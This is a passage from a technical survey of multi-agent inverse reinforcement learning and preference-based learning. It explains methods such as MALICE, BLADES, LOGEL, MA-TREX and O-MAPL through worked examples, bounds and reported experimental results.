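Further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of a term that depends on one player's action and a term that depends on the other's. The zero-sum condition excludes every mixed-motive game. Estimation is also difficult, because the number of samples in their bounds grows with the number of joint actions, which is 25 for two agents with five actions each and nearly ten million for ten such agents. In the two-player case with entropy regularisation, halving the probability of the rarest action multiplies the bound by 16.

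### Searching for rewards by testing deviations

Goktas and colleagues restrict the search to a family of payoff functions with adjustable parameters, written θ. They then set up a contest. One side, the stabiliser, adjusts θ to make the observed behaviour as hard as possible to improve on, while the other side, the destabiliser, looks for each agent's most profitable deviation. If x is the observed behaviour and y contains one alternative policy per agent, the problem is

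min over θ, max over y: Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)]

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and x₋ᵢ the observed behaviour of everyone else. At its largest, the sum is the Nash gap under the payoffs θ, and the stabiliser tries to bring it down to zero.

Suppose we know all the payoffs in the warehouse except c, each robot's payoff when both drive in. We observe red driving in and blue waiting, which gives blue a payoff of 2. The destabiliser's only promising move is to have blue drive in, for a gain of c − 2. If c starts at 4, the gain is 2, and the stabiliser lowers c to 2, where the gain disappears. Every value below 2 is also a solution, so we learn that a collision is no better for blue than waiting, but not how bad it is. The constant game is still a solution too, unless the person who picks the family leaves it out.

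The method's main advantage is speed. Finding an equilibrium of a known game is intractable in general, but this method is given the equilibrium and only has to find the payoffs. Goktas and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time if the gain from each deviation is a convex function of θ and the games meet some other regularity conditions. For Markov games, the method also needs a simulator that supplies gradients, and the guarantee is of limited practical use because its bound on the number of steps grows with the tenth power of the required precision. Halving the permitted error multiplies that bound by about a thousand.

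When the program has only recordings of the experts and no direct access to their policies, it has to find the policies and payoffs together. Goktas and colleagues can then guarantee only that it reaches a point where small adjustments no longer help. They applied this version to data from the Spanish electricity market, where it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. Predicting prices well doesn't establish that the inferred payoffs are the traders' real ones.

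### Equal value, unequal regret

Many users of these methods care less about the true reward than about getting agents that behave as well as the experts. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, ask what "as well" should mean. They imagine a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from the recommendations of an earlier version. If every driver obeys, it is enough that no driver does worse than before. If drivers can ignore the app, it also matters how much they could gain by doing so. The two standards are:

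value gap = the largest amount, over all agents, by which the expert's reward exceeds the copy's

regret gap = (the most any agent can gain by deviating from the copy) − (the most any agent can gain by deviating from the expert)

If the agents choose independently, the first term of the regret gap is the Nash gap, measured as the largest gain any one agent could get by changing its strategy alone. This is also called exploitability. An app can also coordinate its recommendations, so Tang and colleagues use correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by departing from the recommendations it receives.

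With a single agent, the two gaps are the same because deviating replaces the whole policy. The best the agent can get by deviating therefore doesn't depend on which policy it left, and it cancels out. With two agents, a deviator still faces the other agent's copied policy, so the best it can get can depend on that policy.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart the gaps can be. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. The experts cooperate until someone defects, and from then on they always defect. Neither ever defects first, so every recording shows uninterrupted cooperation. A program trained on these recordings learns to cooperate and, having seen nothing else, will probably go on cooperating after a defection too. An agent then earns the following on average:

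| | Agent cooperates throughout | Agent defects throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is an expert | 30 | 14 |
| Partner is a copy | 30 | 50 |

Two copies earn 30 each, the same as two experts, so the value gap is zero. A player who deviates while its partner follows the expert policy gains nothing, because it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, a total of 14 instead of 30. If the partner follows the copied policy, the deviating player earns 5 in every round and the partner earns nothing. The deviating player's total is then 50, a gain of 20, so the regret gap is 20. If games last 100 rounds on average, the regret gap is 200.

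Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game even when a copy matches the recorded behaviour exactly, so more recordings of the same kind don't help.

Inferring a reward first doesn't necessarily help either. Uninterrupted cooperation is equally consistent with two selfish agents who would retaliate and with two agents who value the sum of both payoffs and would never retaliate. An agent trained on that sum would behave like the copy in the table. Even if the program correctly inferred that the experts were selfish, it could end up with agents that always defect, which is another equilibrium of the repeated game. The experts' cooperation depended on a threat of retaliation that they never had to carry out, so a learner can reproduce their cooperation without learning to retaliate.

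### MALICE and BLADES

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for obtaining the missing information. MALICE is for experts who sometimes visit every state, and BLADES is for experts who can answer questions.

MALICE needs only recordings from the experts, but it must also be able to run its own policy in the environment. Suppose the experts occasionally defect by mistake, so that 1% of the recorded rounds follow a defection. A cloned policy that wrongly cooperates in all of these rounds still agrees with the experts 99% of the time, so the error adds little to the loss in ordinary cloning. But if one agent always defected, nine rounds out of ten would follow a defection. MALICE therefore runs the current policy while one agent deviates, and multiplies the error in each state by how much more often the agents reach that state than the experts did. Here that factor is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90,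 which raises the error from 1% to 90%. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every possible deviation by every agent and adjusts the policy to reduce the largest weighted error.

The benefit shows in the bounds. For cloning, the regret gap is at most of the order of

ε · u · H / β

where ε is the average copying error, H is the length of the game, β is how often the experts visit the rarest state, and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost when the experts respond to it. MALICE removes β from the formula, with ε now standing for the reweighted error. In the example β is 0.01, so that is a factor of 100. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound as cloning, although with a single agent it does better because the learner can practise in the environment. Practice shows an agent where a deviation leads, but it can't show what the experts would have done there.

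BLADES also runs the current policy while one agent deviates, but it asks the expert for an action in each state the agents reach, so it needs no slips. Then it adds the answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. In the prisoner's dilemma, asking the expert once what it would do in the round after a defection would reveal that it retaliates. The bound has the same form as for MALICE. But the expert has to be available during training and able to say what it would do in situations it would never get into itself. An earlier version of a navigation app could do this easily, but human drivers might find it hard to say how they would react to something they have never seen.

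Both bounds depend on u, which is small only if the experts can recover from one agent's mistake. If the experts never forgive, a single defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game, so u grows with the game's length. Experts who retaliate for a round or two and then cooperate again keep u small, so they are easier to copy safely.

Neither algorithm is practical as it stands, because both go through every deviation one by one. With ten states and two actions, an agent has about a million ways to respond to the recommendations it receives, so any real application would have to guard against a much smaller set of deviations. Tang and colleagues report no experiments with either algorithm.

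### Bounds on exploitability

Bergerault and colleagues ask what can be guaranteed from recordings of experts at a Nash equilibrium, without asking the experts any questions. If the experts visit every state, a learned policy that exactly matches how often they take each action in each state is identical to theirs, so its Nash gap is zero.

If either condition fails, the gap can be almost as large as the rewards allow. Some imitation methods match only how often the experts visit each state and ignore their actions. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states in which a copy made this way visits each state exactly as often as the experts do, but earns an average reward of −1 per step while they earn 2/3. One agent could recover the whole difference by changing its own actions.

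Real copies are never exact, so one would like to calculate how exploitable a copy is from the size of its copying error. This is hard even for the most favourable case, the smallest Nash gap possible with a given error. Computing that gap is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (PPAD-hard), even if the game has only two players who each move once and all the payoffs are known, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

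An upper limit is available if each expert's policy is dominant. For n agents with copying error ε,

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the factor that multiplies the weight of rewards at each step, so the game effectively lasts 1 / (1 − γ) steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. For two agents, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 20. With ε at 0.05, the formula gives 20, which guarantees nothing. Because ε measures the total difference between two sets of probabilities, 0.05 corresponds to differing from a fully predictable expert's action just 2.5% of the time.

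For experts without dominant policies, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(ε) to the numerator. It measures how far an agent's best reply can move when the others' policies change by ε. In some games, δ jumps to its maximum for any error, however small. For example, a copy may make a mistake only in a state that the experts hardly ever reach, but this can make it worthwhile for another agent to change its actions everywhere to reach that state. Bergerault and colleagues argue that entropy regularisation reduces such jumps because agents that always keep some randomness change their behaviour more gradually. Using the bound still requires working out δ for each game.

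The dominance condition holds for selfish agents in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, who always defect, and for agents trained on the sum of the payoffs, who always cooperate. It fails for the experts in the repeated game, because their best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect. Always defecting isn't dominant there either, since cooperating earns more against a partner who retaliates. The simple guarantee therefore covers agents who cooperate or defect regardless of what their partner does, but not agents who reciprocate.

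## Inferring preferences from experts who are still learning

The experts in the previous section had finished adapting before anyone recorded them. Many people and robots are still adapting when they are recorded, and a method that assumes otherwise can infer the reverse of their preferences. Suppose a delivery robot is learning its way around a warehouse and can take a short route or a long one. It takes the long route on 70 of its first 100 trips, but the share falls from about 90% at the start to about 50% at the end. If we assume settled behaviour and the logistic choice rule, we infer that the long route is worth 0.85 more to the robot than the short one. But the trend suggests the opposite, since the robot is presumably moving away from the long route because the short one has given it higher rewards.

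Mistakes can also show what an expert avoids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who sometimes gets into dangerous situations and then corrects the error. Recordings of skilled driving contain few such errors and corrections.

The version of T-REX that ranks runs by age uses only the fact that later runs tend to be better. One can learn more about the reward from the same recordings by also making an assumption about how the learner changes its policy from one run to the next.

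### Learning from a learner

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a story. Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather while Bob, who doesn't speak their language, watches. Bob can see the moves but doesn't know the rules, and he wants to work out what Alice is trying to achieve and then play better than she does.

The observer receives one batch of recorded states and actions for each version of the learner's policy. Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner gets a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number α, and that it updates its policy by the rule

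π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q₁(s, a′) / α)

Here π₂(a|s) is the new probability of action a in state s. Q₁(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and follows its old policy π₁ afterwards. Taking logarithms gives Q₁ from π₂, apart from a number that depends only on the state. To get the immediate reward, the observer still has to remove what the learner expected to earn later. The result is

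r(s, a) = α · log π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁, π₂) at the next state]

where γ is the discount factor, E an average over possible next states, and KL a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term is there because an action can look bad merely because the learner played badly after it. If the learner has since changed its behaviour a lot in the next state, KL is large and the formula raises the reward for the action that led there. If the policy has stopped changing, KL is zero and the formula gives what one would infer from a settled expert.

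The recovered reward can differ from the true one by a "shaping" term, which adds a bonus for the current state and subtracts the discounted bonus for the next state. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the environment stays the same.

In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer two exact policies. One moved at random and scored −19.7, and the other had been updated once and scored 0.72. From these two poor policies, the observer recovered a reward, and an agent trained on it scored 5.68, the highest possible.

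A real observer has only recordings. The full algorithm first estimates each policy from its recordings, then looks for one reward that explains all the updates, with a separate shaping term for each. Jacq and colleagues tested it on four kinds of learner, with 1,000 recorded actions per update:

| How the learner updated | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
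| Soft policy iteration (the rule above) | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases, although it assumed the wrong α throughout and only one learner followed the rule it assumed. With Q-learning, the observer's average was slightly lower than the learner's, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

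Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robots, using a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots but −0.99 on the Hopper, a one-legged robot, which is worse than the policy the learner started with. They suspect that the Hopper fell so often early on that the algorithm treated lying on the ground as rewarding. If so, even a method designed to handle a learner's early mistakes can infer the wrong reward from them.

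### Following the gradient

The update rule above always improves the policy, but people often get worse for a while before they get better. Ramponi and colleagues assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to increase its reward, so a step may be too large and make the policy worse.

They describe the policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ, and the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as deliveries and collisions. Only the weights ω are unknown. Each update is then

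θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ · Gₜ · ω

where αₜ is now the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and Gₜ contains the effect of a small change in each policy parameter on each feature. Their algorithm, LOGEL, picks the weights that best explain the observed changes by minimising

Σₜ ‖(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − αₜ · Gₜ · ω‖²

For example, say a robot's policy has one parameter, its caution, and a learning rate of 0.1. At first, one more unit of caution would lose 1 delivery and prevent 3 collisions, and the robot raises its caution by 0.2. Later, with fewer collisions left to prevent, another unit would lose 1 delivery and prevent 2 collisions, and the robot raises its caution by 0.1. If d is the value of a delivery and c that of a collision, then

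−d − 3c = 2

−d − 2c = 1

so d = 1 and c = −1. We learn the exchange rate between deliveries and collisions from a robot that is still having collisions.

The example depends on knowing the learning rate, since otherwise 0.2 might be a large step towards a small gain. A policy with many parameters is easier to learn from, because the observer can compare how much each one moved. When LOGEL has only recordings, it estimates the policies by behaviour cloning, then alternates between fitting the learning rates and fitting the weights. Watching more updates reduces only part of the error in the theoretical bound. The rest comes from estimating Gₜ and shrinks only with more recordings of each policy, although it made little difference in a grid-world test.

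In that grid world, LOGEL recovered the weights of four learners that used different algorithms. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on one, which followed the gradient, and needed more updates for two others. LOGEL also found a good reward for the Hopper, but it had a considerable advantage there. Ramponi and colleagues gave it two suitable features, distance moved and effort, while the other method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

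Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace the hand-picked features with a neural network, though they assume a known learning rate. Because the expert's policy changes after every run, there is only one run from which to estimate each policy, so they pool several consecutive runs. Larger pools reduce the noise but mix policies that differ more, and their error bound has a term for each effect.

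### When the partner is learning too

Ramponi and colleagues mention agents that must work out each other's goals before any of them is an expert. But all the experiments above involve one learner in an environment that doesn't change, and a second learner can reverse which action is better for the first. In the aisle game from the background section, if blue waits, the red robot gets 3 for driving and 1 for waiting. If blue drives, red gets 0 for driving and 2 for waiting. So if blue drives 20% of the time, driving earns red 1.2 more than waiting on average, and if blue later drives 80% of the time, driving earns red 1.2 less. Red will first learn to drive and then learn to wait, even though its rewards stay the same. An observer who treats blue as part of a fixed environment will find no fixed reward for driving that explains both changes.

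An observer who also records blue can learn more than from settled experts. Suppose red updates by the soft rule with α = 1, so that its log-odds of driving equal its expected gain from driving. Let x be that gain when blue waits and y the gain when blue drives. The two updates give

0.8x + 0.2y = 1.2

0.2x + 0.8y = −1.2

and the solution, x = 2 and y = −2, matches the true payoffs. At a single equilibrium, each player supplied only one equation for these two unknowns. Here blue's learning supplies the other. As with settled experts, though, one still can't tell whether the game is a social dilemma.

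*Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the approach of Jacq and colleagues to a Markov game in which every agent learns by a multi-agent version of the soft rule. The agents needn't be at equilibrium or share a goal. Each agent infers the others' rewards from their updates while improving its own policy. It can then predict their next updates. The paper proves error bounds for the inferred rewards and the predictions, but these bounds depend on all the agents learning by the assumed rule.

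### Regret, and what bids reveal

One can avoid assuming a particular learning rule by assuming only that the learner does reasonably well over time. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what the others actually did. (The regret gap in the previous section instead compares a copy with the expert.) Suppose red and blue meet ten times at the aisle, and blue waits six times and drives four times. Red would have earned 18 by always driving and 14 by always waiting. If it earned 16, its regret is 2, or 0.2 per meeting.

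An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, if total regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, average regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Several simple algorithms achieve no-regret learning and don't require information about the other agents' rewards.

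Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this assumption to infer what a click is worth to advertisers who bid for places beside search results. The search engine ranks the ads by bid and a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its ad in the same place. The advertisers keep adjusting their bids, so each one faces competitors who are also learning.

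For an advertiser with value v per click and average regret of at most ε, every alternative fixed bid must satisfy

v · ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

where ΔP is how many more clicks per auction the bid would have won, and ΔC is how much more it would have cost. Suppose a higher bid would have won 0.10 more clicks per auction and cost 0.30 more, while a lower bid would have won 0.10 fewer and saved 0.15. With ε at 0.02, the conditions are:

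- Higher bid: 0.10v ≤ 0.30 + 0.02, so v is at most 3.2.
- Lower bid: −0.10v ≤ −0.15 + 0.02, so v is at least 1.3.

The value therefore lies between 1.3 and 3.2. If it were higher, the advertiser should have noticed that bidding more was worthwhile, and if it were lower, that bidding less was worthwhile.

Considering more alternative bids narrows the range of possible values. Suppose a third fixed bid would have won 0.05 more clicks for an extra payment of 0.05. The upper limit on v then falls to 1.4. With ε at zero, no value would fit, because this bid would require v to be at most 1 and the lower bid would require it to be at least 1.5. The smallest ε at which any value fits is about 0.017, where v is about 1.33. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) gets a single estimate this way, by choosing the value that gives the bidder the least regret.

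ΔP and ΔC use the other bidders' actual bids, so the calculation doesn't require those bidders to be at equilibrium, or even to be learning well. It does require knowing the rules of the auction, which determine what a different bid would have won. Even without assuming equilibrium, the method's error shrinks with more data almost as fast as that of an earlier method that relied on equilibrium.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's search auctions. Advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their inferred value. In each account, some listings (pairs of a keyword and an advertisement) had almost no regret, but a larger share had substantial regret, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning how to bid on those listings. The advertisers' true values were unknown, so the method is better tested by how well it predicts behaviour. *Bid Prediction in Repeated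 Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) found that, on similar data from BingAds, methods based on no-regret learning predicted bids better than methods that assumed equilibrium.

This is good evidence that one can learn from people who adapt to each other, but the method infers only one number per bidder. It assumes that bidders care about their own clicks and costs but not about their competitors' results. If several of them quietly agreed to bid low, the method would tend to infer that clicks were worth little to them.

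The same problem affects reciprocal cooperation. The two selfish agents discussed earlier, who cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under threat of retaliation, each earn 3 per round. Always defecting against the partner's recorded moves would have earned 5 per round. Their average regret is therefore 2, because regret takes the partner's moves as given and leaves out the retaliation. An analyst who assumed no regret would have to conclude that each agent gives its partner's payoff at least 2/3 of the weight of its own, even though both agents are selfish and cooperate only to avoid retaliation.

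### Limits on what a learner reveals

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a learner's reward an observer can recover under different assumptions about the learner. The setting has one learner in a fixed environment. The learner sees its rewards, while the observer sees only states and actions and makes a new estimate at every step. One example is a film service whose user is still finding out which films they like.

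They consider a no-regret learner and a Boltzmann learner. In problems with several states, they define regret by replaying the whole episode under the best policy, so regret includes the later consequences of changing an action. Under this definition, the cooperators above would have no regret against a fixed partner who retaliates. The Boltzmann learner follows the logistic rule from the previous section but uses its current estimate of the reward instead of the true reward. Here β replaces λ as the measure of how consistently the learner picks the action it thinks best. Its estimates approach the true reward over time, but β stays the same.

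A guarantee here means that the observer's total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average error disappears. The results are the same for a single repeated choice and for problems with several states:

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probability of each choice | Impossible | Conjectured |
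| The size of every reward | Impossible | Guaranteed |

For the no-regret learner, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to the action the learner took last and 0 to all others. The learner takes bad actions less and less often, so this reward favors bad actions less and less often. The total loss from acting on it exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1 when the learner repeats a single choice, or by at most the number of states in a longer problem. But this method only imitates the learner, and the reward would be of little use in a new environment.

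The impossibility proof uses a learner who always takes the same one of two actions. The rewards might be 1 for that action and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for both. The learner has no regret and behaves identically in both cases. However long the observer watches, its estimate of at least one reward will be off by 0.25 or more in one of the cases. No-regret learners may make informative mistakes, but they aren't guaranteed to.

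A Boltzmann learner keeps choosing options it values less some of the time. Suppose a viewer has, after many choices, picked thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the observer infers that a thriller is worth log(0.6 / 0.3), or 0.69, more than a comedy, and a comedy log(0.3 / 0.1), or 1.10, more than a documentary. Early choices, made before the viewer knew their own taste, distort these estimates, but they become a smaller share of the total as the viewer makes more choices. If the viewer's accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

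This method requires knowing β, because the same choices would imply differences half as large if β were 2. The error bound also grows as the rarest choice becomes rarer. If the viewer picked documentaries 1% of the time instead of 10%, the bound would be about ten times larger.

The Boltzmann viewer isn't a no-regret learner. Even with perfect knowledge of their own taste, they would keep choosing comedies and documentaries and lose about 0.39 per film compared with always choosing thrillers. The observer can recover the full reward only because the viewer never stops making these mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues question whether the model describes people well, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact reward of every option and still choose imperfectly.

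### When the observer takes part

So far the observer has only watched the expert. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who acts in the same environment as the expert, such as a car inferring where a pedestrian wants to go while both cross a junction. The pedestrian may stop because the car kept moving, so the car has to separate the pedestrian's goal from its own influence. How the car drives also affects what it observes next.

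Earlier interactive methods mostly assumed that the two sides had the same reward or exactly opposite ones. Mao and colleagues allow any combination. The car knows how much reward it receives itself and has to infer the pedestrian's. Their algorithm, BISIRL, repeats these steps:

1. It computes policies for both sides from its current estimates of both rewards.
2. The car plays its own part with the real pedestrian and records what happens.
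3. An inner loop adjusts the pedestrian's estimated reward to make the recorded behaviour more likely.
4. An outer loop adjusts the reward estimate that determines the car's own policy, so that the car earns more of its true reward. This step allows for the effect of the change on what the car will infer about the pedestrian.

Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help. The bound on the average squared gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Reaching such a point doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is the true one.

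They compared BISIRL with agents that knew both true rewards, with a method that assumes a shared reward, and with one that learns from recordings made before the observer adapted. These are the observer's scores:

| Test | Rewards known | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed | Earlier recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft, two allies | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
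| Robot and human navigating | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Computer security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL's scores stayed within 5% of those of the agents that knew the rewards. The assumption that agents share a reward worked only in StarCraft, where the allies did share one. The scores come from policies computed for both sides, so a poorly inferred adversary is an easy opponent. The 13.09 in the first row is therefore not a success, since the adversary in that row did worse than the one with the correct reward.

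An observer who takes part could in principle find out how an expert reacts to a deviation, which recordings of settled experts never show. BISIRL chooses its actions only to earn reward, so it doesn't try deviations to gain this information. Its expert already knows its own reward and how to pursue it, so although the expert's behaviour depends on the observer's policy, it isn't a learner in the sense of the earlier methods.

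## Ranking a team and ranking its members

T-REX used ranked recordings to train a single agent that outdid its demonstrator. *MA-TREX* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to teams. A ranker orders recordings of a whole team from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward r(S), where the joint state S contains the states of all the agents. The network trains with the Bradley-Terry loss from the background section, using the sum of r(S) over a recording as that recording's total. As in T-REX, it also trains on pieces of recordings to get more pairs. All the agents then learn together on this single reward, so they adapt to each other but always share a goal.

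An iterative version of MA-TREX goes back to the ranker after each round of training, so the reward isn't fixed in advance as it is in T-REX:

1. It fits a reward to the ranked demonstrations and trains the team on it.
2. It saves recordings of the team from this training, and the ranker compares them.
3. It fits a new reward to these comparisons. The new network starts with the first half of the old network's parameters, because the features that matter in a state probably haven't changed.
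4. It trains the team again on a weighted sum of all the rewards so far, with half of the weight on the newest.

Thanks to the inherited parameters, later rounds need only 500 pairs of recordings, compared with 1,500 in the first.

Huang and colleagues tested MA-TREX in simple simulated worlds. In cooperative navigation, three agents must reach three targets without colliding. In the other two tasks, either one agent tells another where to go or each tells the other. The demonstrators were teams that had trained on the true reward for 500, 1,000 or 1,500 steps. With moderately good demonstrations, MA-TREX clearly beat the demonstrators, while MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL, which copy experts, usually didn't. MA-TREX couldn't improve much on the best demonstrators, who were already close to optimal. With the worst navigation demonstrations, no method did well at first, but within three rounds the iterative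 version of MA-TREX did nearly as well as training on the true reward. The method is designed for human rankers, but Huang and colleagues don't describe using any in their experiments.

### The credit problem

Suppose the red delivery robot delivers three parcels in recording A while the blue one stands by the door, and each robot delivers one parcel in recording B. A ranker who correctly counts the parcels prefers A, although blue did better in B. A program that copies the preferred recording will teach blue to stand by the door.

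Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. It is a problem both for fitting the reward and for training on it. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of a value for red's behaviour and a value for blue's. From the comparison of A and B, we learn only that fast work by red plus idling by blue is worth more than slow work by red plus a delivery by blue. If all values start equal, the first adjustment raises the value of blue's idling as much as the value of red's fast work. Comparing A with a third recording, in which red works fast and blue delivers, would correct this by isolating blue's contribution. But if blue idled every time red worked fast, no number of team labels on those recordings can separate the value of blue's idling from the value of red's fast work.

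Even a correct team reward can be hard to learn from. If the number of parcels red delivers varies from one to five per run, blue will need many runs to learn that its own extra parcel raises the total. This gets harder with more agents.

In *Decoding Global Preferences*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to learn more from team labels by changing the reward model. They used a cascading Transformer, a neural network that models dependencies over time and between agents. It can give some agents and moments more weight than others when predicting a team label. But a better architecture can help only if the recordings contain the necessary variation. In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted this model's predictions against the true rewards on a difficult StarCraft map, and the two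 didn't match.

### O-MAPL: learning values instead of rewards

T-REX and MA-TREX first fit a reward and then train a policy on it, so errors in the reward carry over into the policy. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) combines the two stages and needs only team labels and a fixed set of recordings. The agents never act in the environment during training, so they don't adapt to each other until someone tests them together.

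The method uses a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the team can expect if it takes the joint action a in state s and acts well afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The difference between them gives the immediate reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(next state)]

This is the inverse soft Bellman equation, where γ is the discount factor and E is an average, as before. If Q is 10, the next state is worth 8 and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. Every Q-function therefore implies exactly one reward function, so the program can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model in place of r. It then adjusts Q directly until the implied rewards fit the team labels.

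For this to work, V has to be consistent with Q. Bui and colleagues give the team a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the recorded behaviour, because the recordings contain no information about what happens after very different actions. If μ(a|s) is how often the recorded teams chose a in state s, then

V(s) = β · log Σ μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β)

and the best policy is

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

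For example, suppose the recorded teams chose two joint actions equally often, with Q-values of 4 and 2. With β = 1, V is about 3.43, and the new policy chooses the better action 88% of the time.

A team of ten agents with ten actions each has ten billion joint actions, so a single table or network for Q is impractical. O-MAPL therefore builds Q from a local function qᵢ for each agent, which depends only on that agent's own observation and action:

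Q = Σ wᵢ · qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) + b

It builds V from local functions in the same way. Another network sets the weights wᵢ, which are never negative and can change with the situation. Bui and colleagues found a plain weighted sum more suitable than the deeper mixing networks used in many methods for several agents. They prove that the weighted sum makes the preference objective concave in the local Q-functions and in the weights, and that a two-layer mixture loses this property. The concavity makes training more stable. The proof applies to the values of these functions, not to the parameters of the neural networks that compute them.

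Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the local Q-functions and the weights so that the implied rewards make the team labels more probable. An extra term keeps the rewards from growing without limit.
2. Adjust the local V-functions so that V satisfies the formula above. The program uses a loss that reaches its minimum at the right value, which avoids summing over all joint actions.
3. Train each agent to copy its recorded actions, giving each one the weight exp((Q − V) / β).

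In the example with Q-values of 4 and 2, the better joint action gets a weight of 1.76 and the worse one 0.24. The weight depends on the whole team's action, so agents can learn from information they won't have when they act on their own.

Every agent gets the same weight for the same joint action, which brings back the credit problem in some data sets. Suppose q is 3 if red carries a parcel and 1 if it waits, and 1 if blue works and 0 if it idles, with β and both weights equal to 1. If the robots acted independently in the recordings, choosing each action half the time, red's part cancels out and blue learns to work 73% of the time. If blue instead idled whenever red carried and worked whenever red waited, the recorded joint actions have Q-values of 3 and 2, and blue learns to idle 73% of the time, although the local Q-functions are correct. Bui and colleagues prove a close link between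 each agent's policy and its own Q-function, but they assume that the agents acted independently in the recordings.

### O-MAPL's results

Most of the tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. Bui and colleagues made two sets of labels, with 2,000 pairs of recordings per task. For the rule-made labels, they drew recordings from poor, medium and expert data sets and always preferred the one from the better set. For the model-made labels, they gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a description of each recording, including details such as the units' health and positions, and asked which was better.

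Averaging the reported win rates over all 19 tasks gives the following percentages:

| Method | Rule-made labels | Model-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the preferred recordings | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| Each agent learns from the team labels separately | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| Learn a reward first, then the policies | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Add local Q-functions with equal weights | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 |

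Agents that learned separately did worse than agents that copied the preferred recordings. Training attributed the team's label to each agent's own behaviour alone, so each got credit and blame for what the others did. With rule-made labels, summing the local Q-functions raised the average win rate by about ten points, and learning the weights added fewer than three more. Win rates often varied around these averages by 20 points or more on a single task, so small differences on one map don't mean much. But with rule-made labels, O-MAPL, which learns the weights, beat the equal-weight version on 16 of the 19 tasks.

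Bui and colleagues also ran tests on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents, using 1,000 pairs per task, all labeled by rules. On the one-legged Hopper, O-MAPL scored 1,114 and the next best method scored 890. On the other two robots, its lead was smaller than the variation between results.

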